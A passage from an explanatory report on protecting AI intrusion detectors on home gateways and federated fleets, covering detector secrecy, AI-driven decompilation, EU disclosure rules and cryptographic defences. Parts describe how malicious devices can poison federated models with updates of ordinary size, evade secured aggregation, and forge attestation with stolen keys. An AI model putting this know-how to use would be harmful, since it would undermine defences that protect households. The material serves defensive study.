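Suppose the bank hides its bar of 60. If applicants think it is 57, those from 50 to 56 raise their scores only to 57 and fail. Those from 57 to 59 think they have already passed, so they do nothing and also fail. As a result of this 3-point error, every creditworthy applicant between 50 and 59 is denied a loan. If applicants think the bar is 63 instead, only those from 50 to 52 are denied, because they think they can't reach it.

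Ghalme and colleagues call the applicants whose result depends on whether they respond to $f$ or $\hat f$ the enlargement set, $E$. They prove that everyone in this set gets approval under the published rule and denial under the secret one. The price of opacity is positive if

$$P(E)>2\,\mathrm{err}(f^*,f^*)+2\epsilon_1,$$

where $\mathrm{err}(f^*,f^*)$ is the error rate of the best possible rule when applicants know it, and $\epsilon_1$ is how much worse the bank's own published rule would do. Together, these two terms are the published rule's error rate. The proof is short. Secrecy corrects a mistake only for people in $E$ whom the published rule would wrongly approve, and their share can't exceed that error rate. If $E$ is more than twice as large, secrecy must create more mistakes than it corrects.

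The researchers also simulated this behaviour with 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, treating the site's risk scores as the correct answers. Secrecy lowered the bank's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen few other results, and by about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had little information, the bank wrongly denied roughly half of the creditworthy ones.

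Secrecy can also lower the error rate, which matters for intrusion detection. Malware alters its traffic to evade a detector, but uninfected cameras don't. If everyone in $E$ is an attacker, each denial caused by secrecy is correct, and hiding the rule lowers the error rate by exactly $P(E)$. The case for publishing is stronger where honest parties adapt as well. For example, a camera maker might redesign its software updates to avoid false alarms, and would need to know what triggers them.

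### AI shortens the life of firmware secrets

Secrets in firmware, the software built into a device, have become harder to keep in 2026. Decompilation, which rebuilds readable source code from a finished program, used to take experts a very long time. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reported in October that AI now does it easily. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* describes the same change for Photoshop and bank mainframes. AI agents do well at decompilation partly because they can check their work against the original program.

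As an example of the time involved, *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes three months of work with AI agents on a popular shooting game. The agents used more than 500 billion tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* and reports that 83 per cent of the rebuilt functions match the original byte for byte.

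Reverse-engineering tools are also improving quickly. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a set of challenges based on private compiled programs. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0 per cent of the challenges on the first attempt, compared with 55.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

An attacker usually needs much less than a full reconstruction. The alarm threshold, or the code that decrypts the weights, may be enough. Decompilation doesn't help if the attacker can't read the firmware off the chip, and it can't recover a key that the chip never releases. But an operator should no longer rely on the firmware being tedious to read.

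The same tools can help independent reviewers study products whose makers won't share the code. In Anderson's terms, AI lowers $\lambda$ for everyone, and as $\lambda$ approaches 1, open and closed systems become equally hard to attack, however much testing each side does.

### How much time does secrecy buy?

Secrecy can still be useful if the operator replaces the model before attackers can extract it. Suppose extraction takes $x$ weeks from the day of release, and the operator replaces the model every $r$ weeks. The attacker then has a current copy for this share of the time:

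$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{x}{r}\right).$$

The table uses hypothetical extraction times, with the shorter one representing an attacker who has better tools.

| Weeks between replacements | Extraction takes 6 weeks | Extraction takes 1 week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Never current | Current for 3 of 4 weeks |
| 8 | Current for 2 of 8 weeks | Current for 7 of 8 weeks |
| 26 | Current for 20 of 26 weeks | Current for 25 of 26 weeks |

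Monthly replacement gives complete protection against the slower attacker and very little against the faster one. The calculation assumes that each extraction takes as long as the last. An attacker who spends six weeks getting past a gateway's protection may need only a day to copy the next model, unless the operator changes the protection too. In a federated fleet, anyone who controls a participating gateway has the model as soon as it arrives, so $x$ is zero and replacement doesn't keep the weights secret.

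Late updates can also cancel the benefit, even with the four-week schedule and six-week extraction time that look safe in the table. A gateway that installs every model eight weeks late runs each one from week 8 to week 12 after release. The attacker has a copy by week 6, so this gateway never runs a model that is still secret.

A new model must also differ enough from the old one to stop attacks prepared on a copy of the old model. Retraining on similar data may change the weights without changing which traffic gets through. Before relying on a replacement schedule, an operator can prepare evasions against the old model and count how many still work on the new one.

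## What does the law require to be disclosed, and to whom?

An operator isn't entirely free to keep its detector secret, because EU law requires makers of connected products to disclose documents, logs, data and security flaws. How much this helps an attacker depends on who receives the information. An attacker can read public notices and can buy a gateway to get the information customers receive, but would need a break-in or a corrupt official to get a regulator's files.

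Three EU laws matter most here. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk, the Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital parts, and the Data Act gives users access to the data their products generate. These are the main duties as of December 2026:

| Recipient | What they can get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Details of security flaws, once the maker has fixed them (Cyber Resilience Act) | 11 December 2027 |
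| Product's user | Data from their own product (Data Act) | 12 September 2025 |
| Professional deployer | Instructions and logs for high-risk AI (AI Act) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Affected person | An explanation of certain decisions (AI Act) | In practice, 2 December 2027 |
| Regulator | Technical documentation, logs and sometimes source code (AI Act) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
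| Regulator | The list of software components, on request (Cyber Resilience Act) | 11 December 2027 |
| National security-response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Flaws that attackers are already using (Cyber Resilience Act) | 11 September 2026 |

### Which edge systems count as high-risk?

Most of the AI Act's disclosure duties apply only to high-risk systems. This category covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. It also covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

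A safety component is a part meant to prevent harm, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) use household heating as an example. Software that tunes a gas burner for efficiency could qualify if its failure might produce carbon monoxide, but software that only schedules the heating would not, because its failure would only leave the house cold or raise the heating bill.

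The household malware detector is harder to classify. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes an earlier official reading that would have made AI security components of wireless devices high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since narrowed the product route to that category. An outside assessment no longer counts if the law requires it only because of risks unrelated to health and safety. That probably excludes an ordinary home gateway. A gateway that protects a gas boiler or a medical device might still qualify, since the Commission's draft accepts that a security component can be high-risk if its failure could endanger someone.

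The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples of electricity grid systems that are high-risk and others that are not. A system that only monitors a grid's communication network for intruders is not high-risk, because the AI Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from this part of Annex III. As McCann FitzGerald points out in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a system outside Annex III could still be high-risk through the product route.

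The examples are less clear about detectors that monitor the grid's operation. A detector that looks for anomalies to support decisions about load or shutdowns is high-risk, but one that looks for anomalies for a human operator to check is not. Providers would probably struggle to tell these apart, since operators usually check anomalies in order to decide something. The Commission wrote its draft guidelines before the July amendments, so the final version may classify these detectors differently.

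### Later dates and a long exemption

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for the product route, mainly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out by then, and it concerns quality management.

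If a company sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

It is unclear whether a federated fleet keeps the exemption as it trains, because the weights change in every round while the architecture and purpose stay the same. The AI Act doesn't require a new conformity assessment for learning that the provider planned and documented in advance, which suggests that routine rounds wouldn't end the exemption either. But that rule concerns a different test, and a regulator could disagree.

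### What goes to regulators and to other companies

The technical documentation is the most revealing document. It covers the system's architecture, design choices, training data, tests and security measures so that authorities and official assessors can check compliance. Authorities can also demand source code, but only if they need it to assess the system and other ways of testing have proved insufficient. They must protect what they receive and ask only for what is strictly necessary.

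An attacker could still steal a regulator's copy, and one agency may hold files on many products. The attacker would gain the most from files on sealed products. Files on a federated detector would add little, because anyone with a participating gateway already has the weights.

Deployers, meaning organisations that use a system professionally, must receive instructions that cover its accuracy, its known limits, circumstances that could make it less reliable, and how to collect and read its logs. Providers and deployers generally have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act leaves the content of those logs fairly open, except for systems that identify people remotely by face or other biometrics. It doesn't require an attribution for each decision. A householder isn't a deployer, because the definition excludes personal use.

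An attacker can get the instructions more easily than the technical documentation, since any business can buy the product. A warning that a detector performs poorly on short connections is as useful to someone writing malware as it is to a utility that has to plan around the weakness.

The 2026 amendments also specify that when another company turns a provider's system into a new high-risk product, the original provider must supply adequate documentation, disclose known failure modes and give targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may convert its system to high-risk use. A criminal could in theory set up a company to obtain this material, but buying a gateway is much simpler, since the company would take on the legal duties of a provider and leave a paper trail.

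### Users' own data

The Data Act covers more edge systems than the AI Act's high-risk rules because it applies to connected products whether or not they contain AI. Users can get free access to the data their product generates, in real time where relevant and technically feasible. They can also have the data sent to another company, such as a repair service. Makers must build direct access to the data into products that enter the market after 12 September 2026, where this is relevant and feasible.

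The right covers fairly raw data, such as sensor readings and signs of a malfunction. It excludes information that a company derives from that data through substantial further investment, especially with complex proprietary algorithms. A camera's owner could therefore ask for its activity records and error codes, but probably not for the detector's anomaly scores, attributions or weights.

Companies can refuse access to data only on limited grounds. The parties can agree to restrict access if it would undermine the product's legal security requirements and seriously harm people's health, safety or security. A fear that telemetry might help someone study the detector would rarely meet that standard. For trade secrets, the company must first agree on protective measures with the user. It can withhold the data if the user won't agree or breaks the agreement, and it can refuse outright only in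 exceptional cases, when serious economic damage is highly likely despite those measures. It must notify the authorities when it withholds or refuses data on these grounds.

The security risk seems modest, because a user gets data about their own device and can often observe much of it anyway. Stolen accounts are a bigger worry, because a burglar who took over a household's account could request a live feed showing when people were home. The company therefore needs to check who is requesting the data.

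### Reporting flaws

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must then send a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The reports go to a national security-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves.

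These duties already apply, including to products sold years ago. They took effect on 11 September 2026, and the main obligations follow on 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

Dozens of security experts objected to this scheme in an open letter in 2023, while the law was still under negotiation. They warned that a collection of unfixed flaws would attract spies and criminals. The reports concern only flaws that somebody is already exploiting, so at least one attacker knows about each, but a leak would inform any who don't. The final law lets a national team delay passing on a report when there are good security reasons.

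It is unclear how the scheme applies to evasion. The law defines a vulnerability as any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to include a detector's failure to catch malware that pads its packets. But a manufacturer can't fix every such weakness, and may not know that one exists until long after attackers have started using it.

Once a security update is available, the manufacturer must publish what the update fixed. If the risks of publishing outweigh the benefits, it can delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update. The delay helps when patches reveal flaws, but it doesn't protect devices that never install updates.

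The UK's rules for consumer connected products require much less. Since 29 April 2024, makers have had to avoid universal default passwords, publish a contact for reporting flaws, and state how long the product will receive security updates. They don't have to list components or document any AI. Even the update period, which helps buyers decide when to replace a camera, also shows attackers when its flaws will no longer be fixed.

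### Is a software bill of materials a roadmap for attackers?

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program and their versions. Manufacturers often build firmware largely from other people's code, so a flaw in one library can affect thousands of products. Defenders can use the list to find out which products are affected.

The common objection to disclosing a software bill of materials (SBOM), the list of components in a product, is that it also gives attackers a roadmap. Someone who knows that a gateway contains an old encryption library can look up the library's flaws instead of searching for them. In *SBOM Myths vs. Facts* (2021), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration accepted that attackers can use SBOMs, but argued that they don't need them because they can examine the software directly or try known exploits on every device they find. It also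 argued that defenders gain more, since an SBOM is also a "roadmap for the defender".

Suppose an attacker's scanning tool identifies 46 of the 50 components in a gateway's firmware. The attacker would learn only four more from a full component list, while a hospital that owns 200 kinds of device and has no time to scan any of them would learn nearly all 50. AI tools that reverse-engineer firmware strengthen the case for disclosing the list, because they reduce what it adds for attackers.

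The reply is weaker when attackers can't obtain the firmware, because the list may be their only source. It also depends on defenders being able to act. If the manufacturer no longer issues updates, an owner who finds a flawed library can only isolate the device or throw it away, while an attacker can use the flaw for as long as the device stays online.

Like the US guidance, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act separates making a list of components from publishing it. Manufacturers must draw up the list but don't have to make it public. An authority can obtain it with a reasoned request, and customers see it only if the manufacturer chooses to share it. The objection that these lists give attackers a roadmap therefore has little force against the EU rule. A better complaint might be that the rule gives defenders too little, because the list need only cover top-level components. Log4j, the logging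 library whose flaw caused a worldwide emergency in December 2021, was often several layers down.

### Lists of AI models

Some formats for these lists now cover AI models too. Since version 3.0, the widely used SPDX format has had optional fields for details of a model, including how the developers trained it, its hyperparameters and its decision threshold. A manufacturer that filled in all of these fields would disclose much more than a list of libraries does.

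A plain inventory would help defenders. Because companies share models, an inventory could help a developer learn that a model it uses had leaked through another company's product. If a supplier discovered that it had distributed a poisoned model, its customers could use the inventory to find the affected devices.

Models differ from software in what a name and version number reveal. A software library with no known flaws gives an attacker little to work with, but a model with no known flaws is still open to evasion by anyone who has a copy. If the inventory names a public model, anyone can download it and practice attacks on it. Defenders also have less to look up, because evasion weaknesses don't come with a list of affected versions, and a newer version may have the same weakness.

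The argument that attackers don't need the list applies to a federated fleet, where a participant already holds the model, but not to an outsider attacking a sealed device. For sealed devices, the names and versions of models seem safe enough to share with customers under contract, but there is little reason to publish thresholds and training settings.

### Do legal duties put explanations in attackers' hands?

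Sánchez Collado argues that mandatory explainability creates a new channel between models and attackers, and expects explanations to reach external auditors and system integrators. The dissertation's experiments show what an attacker could do with attributions, but not whether the law would require giving an attacker access to them.

The right to an explanation is the only provision in the AI Act that gives members of the public explanations of individual decisions. It covers decisions that are based on Annex III systems and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It expressly excludes critical infrastructure, so nobody can use it to ask why a substation's detector raised an alarm. It also leaves out systems that are high-risk only through the product route. The right took effect in August 2026, but it depends on a classification that doesn't apply until December 2027.

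Where the right does apply, it requires a clear account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, which need not include numbers for each feature. Suppose a company uses handheld scanners to rank warehouse workers and dismisses those at the bottom. A dismissed worker could learn that slow scanning was the main reason. Workers could pool their explanations and work out roughly where the cutoff lies, but extracting a model this way would be very slow because each new explanation would require another dismissal. The EU's data protection law gives people a similar right over fully automated decisions, and that right also concerns decisions about people, not network packets.

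Attackers could more realistically get explanations through deployers. The Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output, but it doesn't prescribe SHAP or any other method. A provider might meet this duty with a screen that shows attributions for every alarm. Anyone with an analyst's login, including an intruder who stole one, could then collect thousands of explanations. This exposure would result from the provider's design choice, since written guidance or a less detailed display might also satisfy the law.

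Most of the detectors that Sánchez Collado attacked look for intruders in grid communications, so they probably aren't high-risk, judging by the Commission's examples. The classifier for power disturbances comes closer to qualifying as high-risk. Operators may still add explanations to such systems because they find them useful or expect auditors to ask for them, but the AI Act doesn't require them to.

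The AI Act also gives providers a reason to limit disclosure. Providers of high-risk systems must protect them against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality, so an explanation screen that made evasion easy could put a provider in breach. Since the 2026 amendments, the Act has stated explicitly that a product can meet this duty by satisfying the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements. Those requirements don't name poisoning or evasion, but the Cyber Resilience Act's preamble tells manufacturers of high-risk AI to consider both in their risk assessments. Protection against these attacks will therefore depend heavily on whether the people who write and check the assessments know how they work.

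## Can updates and devices be checked without exposing them?

An operator that can read every update can look for poisoned ones, but it may also learn what each household's devices recorded. Cryptographic methods can hide the updates from the server and still prove some facts about them. Special hardware can do something similar for the software on a device.

### Adding up hidden values

Secure aggregation lets a server add up updates without seeing any individual update. Suppose three gateways hold the values 4, 5 and 90, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 100. Each pair of gateways agrees on a random mask that the server doesn't know: 37 for the first and second, 62 for the first and third, and 81 for the second and third. One gateway in each pair adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

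| Gateway | True value | Calculation | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 + 37 + 62 = 103 | 3 |
| Second | 5 | 5 − 37 + 81 = 49 | 49 |
| Third | 90 | 90 − 62 − 81 = −53 | 47 |

The server adds 3, 49 and 47 and gets 99, which is also the sum of the true values because the masks cancel out. The server can't learn anything about a true value from a single message, since the random masks make every value from 0 to 99 equally likely. Real systems do this for every parameter in the model.

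If the third gateway drops out before sending, the server gets 3 + 49 = 52 instead of 9, because the masks 62 and 81 no longer cancel. The gateways therefore exchange pieces of their secrets in advance, so those still online can help the server remove the leftover masks.

The server now knows the total but not that the third gateway supplied 90 of it. With only three gateways, a total of 99 might look odd. In a fleet of 1,000 gateways with values between 0 and 10, one value of 90 would raise a total of about 5,000 by less than 2 per cent, which ordinary variation could easily hide. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out that secure aggregation protects confidentiality but can't stop a device from sending a harmful update. Secure aggregation also rules out the median, the trimmed mean and Krum in their usual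 form. An operator that gives it up to use these defences exposes the devices to gradient inversion.

### Proving that a hidden value is small

Suppose the rule is that no value may exceed 10. Each gateway first sends a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope: the server can't read the value inside, and the gateway can't change it later. A common form is

$$C=g^{w}h^{r},$$

where $w$ is the value, $r$ is a random mask, and $g$ and $h$ are public. Multiplying two commitments adds the values inside them, so the server can work with sums without opening any single envelope.

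The gateway can then use binary digits to prove that the hidden value is in range. Four binary digits can represent only the numbers from 0 to 15, so the gateway commits to four digits, proves that each is 0 or 1, and proves that together they make up its value. It does the same for 10 minus its value. The first gateway can do this for 4 and 6. The third can't, because 90 needs seven binary digits. The server rejects the third gateway and learns nothing about the other two values except that neither exceeds 10. A proof that reveals only whether a claim is true is called a zero-knowledge proof.

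*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) applied range proofs to whole model updates. The system can limit either the change in each parameter or the length of the whole update vector. For an update with about 262,000 parameters, a machine with two processor cores took around eight minutes to create the proofs. Each device also had to send 51 to 75 megabytes, at least 48 times as much as without protection.

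RoFL can save time by checking only a random sample of parameters, which the server picks after the devices have committed to their values. If 0.5 per cent of the parameters break the limit, a sample of 3,700 misses all of them with probability

$$0.995^{3700}\approx 10^{-8}.$$

On a faster machine, sampling cut the time from 154 seconds to 9. Sampling would probably miss an attacker who changed only a few parameters, though a change that small may not be enough for a useful attack. Sampling doesn't work for the limit on the update's overall length.

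### Removing a cheater

If the server discards the third gateway's 47, the remaining masks don't cancel, just as when a gateway drops out. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) points out that RoFL then has to abandon the round, so a single malicious device could stop training altogether by cheating in every round.

EIFFeL avoids this by splitting each update into shares. For example, the first gateway hides its 4 in the line $4+3x$ and the second hides its 5 in the line $5+2x$. Each gives one verifier the height of its line at $x=1$ and another verifier the height at $x=2$. The first verifier receives 7 and 7, the second receives 10 and 9, and neither can work out a line from one point. They add what they received, giving 14 and 19. The server finds the line through those two points, $9+5x$, whose constant term is the total, 9. If the third gateway fails its check, the verifiers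 leave its shares out of their sums.

The devices check each other's updates. Each device sends the others encrypted shares of its update and of a proof that the update passes the server's test. The devices combine their results, and the server uses error correction to get the right answer even if some of them send false results. This works as long as fewer than about a third of the devices are malicious.

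EIFFeL can run many kinds of test, such as comparing an update's direction with one the server computed from clean data, much as FLTrust does. But it tests each update separately, so it can't run a rule like Krum, which compares updates with each other.

With 100 devices, a tenth of them malicious, and updates compressed to 1,000 numbers, a round took 2.4 seconds and used 13.3 megabytes per device. A larger image model, compressed from 273,000 parameters to 10,000 numbers, took 20.5 seconds and used 132 megabytes, and the compression lowered its accuracy by about 7 per cent. The time and data needed also rise steeply with the number of devices, because every device checks every other device.

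ACORN, which Bell and colleagues presented in 2023, comes in two versions that prove the same kinds of limit as RoFL. One abandons the sum when it detects cheating, while the other traces the cheaters and removes them. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) reports that the second version needs 9 to 13 rounds of messages to compute one sum with 1,000 devices. This is a serious drawback on poor connections. If 1 per cent of devices drop out in each round of messages, about 12 per cent are lost after 13 rounds.

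Armadillo needs only three rounds, which would lose about 3 per cent, but each device does more work. For an update with about 16,000 parameters, the published timings add up to 15 seconds on one core of an Apple M4 laptop chip, compared with about 9 seconds for ACORN. The ACORN figure is an estimate because the paper includes no implementation of the version that removes cheaters. An Armadillo device also sends about 660 kilobytes.

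Armadillo's privacy proof assumes that the server follows the protocol, though it may try to infer private data from what it receives. Ma and colleagues argue that RoFL and ACORN are no better, because nobody has proved that they protect privacy against a dishonest server once range proofs are added. EIFFeL has such a proof but requires sending much more data.

### Poison of ordinary size

The third gateway could send 10 in every round instead of 90, and its range proof would be valid. Range proofs therefore don't stop attacks that stay within the honest range.

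Lycklama and colleagues measured how much harm such updates can do. Their attacker controlled one of the 30 devices chosen in each round and tried to make the model misread certain handwritten digits but otherwise work normally. With no limit on an update's length, the attacker succeeded in a single round by making its update 30 times larger. Adding a limit stopped this attack.

An attacker who took part in every round had more success, depending on the target. Attempts to make the model read ordinary sevens as ones succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time, but the success rate reached 50 per cent after 75 rounds for sevens with a crossbar, which were rare in the data. Honest devices had few such sevens, so their updates did little to correct the error.

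This is worrying for intrusion detectors, because traffic from new malware is also rare in homes with honest gateways. A malicious gateway might gradually train the detector to treat such traffic as harmless, although the experiments used images and didn't test this. Lycklama and colleagues consider a long attack unlikely in fleets of hundreds of thousands of devices, where the server would rarely choose the same attacker twice. But the Raspberry Pi network has only three routers, and all of them take part in every round.

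The limit is also hard to set. In their tests, 1.5 times the median length of the updates worked well. A much tighter limit slowed training because honest devices had to shrink their updates. Devices in households with unusual data would probably have to shrink theirs the most.

### Voting between groups

*CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) limits the damage from malicious devices without proving anything about their updates. It divides the devices into groups, trains a separate model in each group and makes every decision by a vote of the models.

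Suppose 15 of 20 models classify some traffic as hostile and 5 classify it as harmless. A malicious device can corrupt only its own group's model, so at worst it moves one vote from the right answer to the wrong one and narrows the lead by two. Four malicious devices cannot erase the lead of 10, but a fifth can produce a tie. The certified accuracy for $m$ malicious devices is the share of test cases in which the right answer's lead is large enough to withstand them, whatever they do.

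CARVY-FL improves on an earlier system that formed groups of devices at random. Its server first sorts the devices by the kind of data they hold, then puts one device of each kind into every group. In a simulation with 100 devices and MNIST digits, certified accuracy stayed above 80 per cent with up to five malicious devices, compared with up to two when groups were random. With a single shared model, certified accuracy was close to zero as soon as one device was malicious.

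The sorting conflicts with privacy because the server uses each device's first update to infer what kind of data the device holds, so secure aggregation can't hide that update. In the MNIST tests, the sorting was correct every time. On household gateways, the same step might show the operator which homes have cameras. Secure aggregation could still protect later training within each group, but a sum over five devices hides less than a sum over 100.

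The guarantee also assumes that a malicious device affects only one group, but a false first update could change how the server sorts the devices. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could influence which group they are put in. The test data were unusually tidy because the five kinds of device had no classes in common. A gateway would have to store and run all 20 models, or send its traffic elsewhere to be classified.

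### Checking the server

These systems check the devices but rely on the server to combine the updates correctly. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, let anyone check the server's work:

1. Each device publishes signed commitments to its update on an append-only public record, and sends the readable update to the server.
2. The server adds up the updates and measures how closely each one points in the same direction as the total.
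3. It drops the updates that fall below a published threshold and averages the rest.
4. It publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it did this correctly for every update on the record.

In step 4, the server multiplies each update by a hidden digit, 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected, and proves the digit is correct. Outsiders can't tell which updates it rejected or even how many. The server can't leave out an honest device unnoticed, because the proofs must cover everything devices published before the deadline.

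The rule had to be simple, because sorting and comparing hidden numbers takes a lot of computation. It still performed well in tests with six attacks, losing an average of 2.7 percentage points of accuracy. The median rule lost 2.8, and an earlier method by some of the same researchers, which is too complex to prove efficiently, lost 1.8. The proofs took minutes to create and check and needed hundreds of megabytes. The researchers have in mind organisations such as hospitals, not fleets of home gateways.

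The design protects updates from the public, but the server reads all of them. An auditor can therefore confirm that the operator followed the rule, but a household still has to trust the operator with its data.

### What a public record gives away

A public record can show who took part and when, even if the commitments reveal nothing. If the signatures identify the gateways, a gap in one gateway's record might suggest that a household's connection was down or that nobody was home. An operator could reduce this risk by using signatures that prove a gateway belongs to a group without identifying it.

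Lesaignoux and colleagues hide rejections partly because attackers could use the feedback to move their updates gradually closer to the rejection threshold. But this also prevents an honest household from finding out whether the server rejected its update. By contrast, EIFFeL publishes a list of rejected devices so that an honest device can dispute a false rejection. Attackers gain less from this feedback because EIFFeL's test is public, so they can check their updates against it in advance.

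Append-only logs can also protect other records, such as model versions and alarm histories. Each entry contains a short fingerprint, called a hash, of the entry before it. If an operator changed an entry from March, every later fingerprint would change, and an auditor who had kept the latest one would notice. Auditors also need to compare fingerprints with each other, because an operator could show each of them a different log.

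A signed log proves that nobody changed an entry after its author wrote it, but the entry may have been false from the start.

### Proofs of training and inference

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle cover a model's whole calculation. For inference, the operator would commit to the detector's weights and prove that they produced a particular verdict. In the earlier example, the operator could prove that the hidden weights gave the smart plug a score of 6 without revealing that they were 0.02 and 0.5. The plug's owner would then know that the operator had used the approved model. The proof doesn't hide the scores, so anyone who collected enough of them could still work out the weights.

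For training, a device would commit to its data and prove that its update came from running the agreed steps on that data. This would stop an attacker from inventing an update, but not from training on mislabelled or staged traffic, because a device that followed the steps on such data would still produce a valid proof.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. Lycklama and colleagues compared proof systems on the simple task of proving that 8,192 hidden numbers were all within a range. A system specialised for ranges took 5.5 seconds, while general-purpose ones took between three and a half minutes and almost five hours. A training step needs a general-purpose system and involves far more arithmetic than a range check, so small devices are unlikely to produce proofs of training with the methods tested.

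### Checking the software with attestation

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the rest of the device's software can't read or change. Microsoft's *Securing the intelligent edge* notes that ARM and Intel processors offer such areas. With attestation, the chip can prove to a server what is running there:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip and certifies the matching public key.
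2. Before the software starts, the chip computes its hash.
3. The server sends a fresh random number to prevent replay.
4. The chip signs the hash together with that number.
5. The server checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software.
6. If both are correct, the server sends the model or a decryption key in a form that only the protected area can read.

Attestation can make a device's reports much more informative. In the earlier example, a healthy report left the chance of compromise at 5 per cent. If attestation detected nine in ten compromised gateways, a healthy report would lower that chance to about 0.5 per cent.

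The server can use the same technology to ease the conflict between privacy and poisoning detection. Devices check that the server's protected area runs an approved aggregation program, then send their updates encrypted for that area. The program can read every update and apply any aggregation rule, including the median or Krum, while the operator sees only the result. Devices must then trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator. Lesaignoux and colleagues cite SEAR as an example of this approach.

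A valid report proves which software started on a genuine chip, but not that the software is free of flaws, that nobody has exploited it since it started, or that its input is accurate. If an attacker holds a warm cloth against a temperature sensor, approved software will still report the wrong temperature. An attacker could also connect an infected camera to an uncompromised gateway, which would then learn from the camera's traffic. The report is also a form of telemetry, because it reveals the software version.

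### Attackers who hold the device

Attestation is reliable only if the signing key stays secret. In October 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on trusted execution environments in server processors: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three used a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory, and the equipment cost about $1,000 or less. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys used for attestation. An attacker with such a key can sign a report that makes an unprotected computer look like a protected one.

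These attacks require access to the memory modules. Guards and locks can prevent that in a data centre, but a gateway's owner has the device at home and can take as long as necessary. The attacks may not work in the same form on cheap gateways, because many have memory inside the chip or soldered to the board, but such gateways also tend to have weaker protection.

### One vendor's design

Microsoft's September 2026 post *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* describes how a supplier might decide whether to send a model's weights to a customer's equipment. Attestation shows whether the supplier can trust the platform. Provenance, a signed history of where each component came from and how it was built, shows whether the supplier can trust the model and the other files that run there. The design requires both because either the platform or the model can be compromised even when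 the other is sound.

The computer that built a component must pass the same checks, as must the system that built that computer's software, and so on back to hardware that the supplier accepts. The device must keep sending fresh evidence of its state, and its permission to use the weights expires if that evidence no longer matches the approved state.

The lease is awkward for devices that work offline. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that offline operation can delay patches and oversight. Microsoft says such devices should check themselves locally and postpone risky operations when they can't provide acceptable evidence. An operator would have to decide whether a gateway that loses its connection should keep running an old detector or stop protecting the home.

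Federated learning doesn't fit the design easily either. The design treats changes made on site as departures from the approved state, but a gateway that trains changes its model in every round. The operator would probably need to approve the training program and log each new model as that program's output. The log would record how each model was produced, but it wouldn't show whether someone had poisoned the data.

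The post describes a design but reports no tests of it. It also states that software checks can't detect everything. The design leaves the rest to physical controls, which a home gateway doesn't have.

### What can a small device run?

None of the five papers on federated learning in this table tested a battery-powered sensor, so the last column is an estimate.

| Method | What the auditor learns | What others learn | Cost | Battery-powered sensor? |
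|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | The sum of the updates | The new shared model | Milliseconds and kilobytes to agree on masks | Probably, with a small model |
| RoFL | The sum; whether each update is within the limit | The new shared model | About 8 minutes and 51–75 MB for 262,000 parameters | No |
| Armadillo | As with RoFL, and it removes cheaters | The new shared model | About 15 seconds and 0.66 MB for 16,000 parameters | Unlikely |
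| EIFFeL | The sum; which devices failed the test | Which devices failed the test | 2.4 seconds and 13.3 MB for 1,000 numbers | No |
| CARVY-FL | Each device's first update and kind of data | The group models | Up to 20 models to store and run | Unlikely |
| Public proofs by Lesaignoux and colleagues | Whether the server followed the rule | Who took part; the server reads every update | Minutes and hundreds of MB | Unlikely |
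| Attestation | Which software started | Nothing, if the report is encrypted | A suitable chip and one signature per check | Yes, with such a chip |
| Signed log | Whether anyone changed the record | Whatever the operator publishes | One hash and one signature per entry | Yes, if a gateway stores it |
| Proof of training | Whether the device followed the agreed steps | Nothing further | Far more than a range proof | No |

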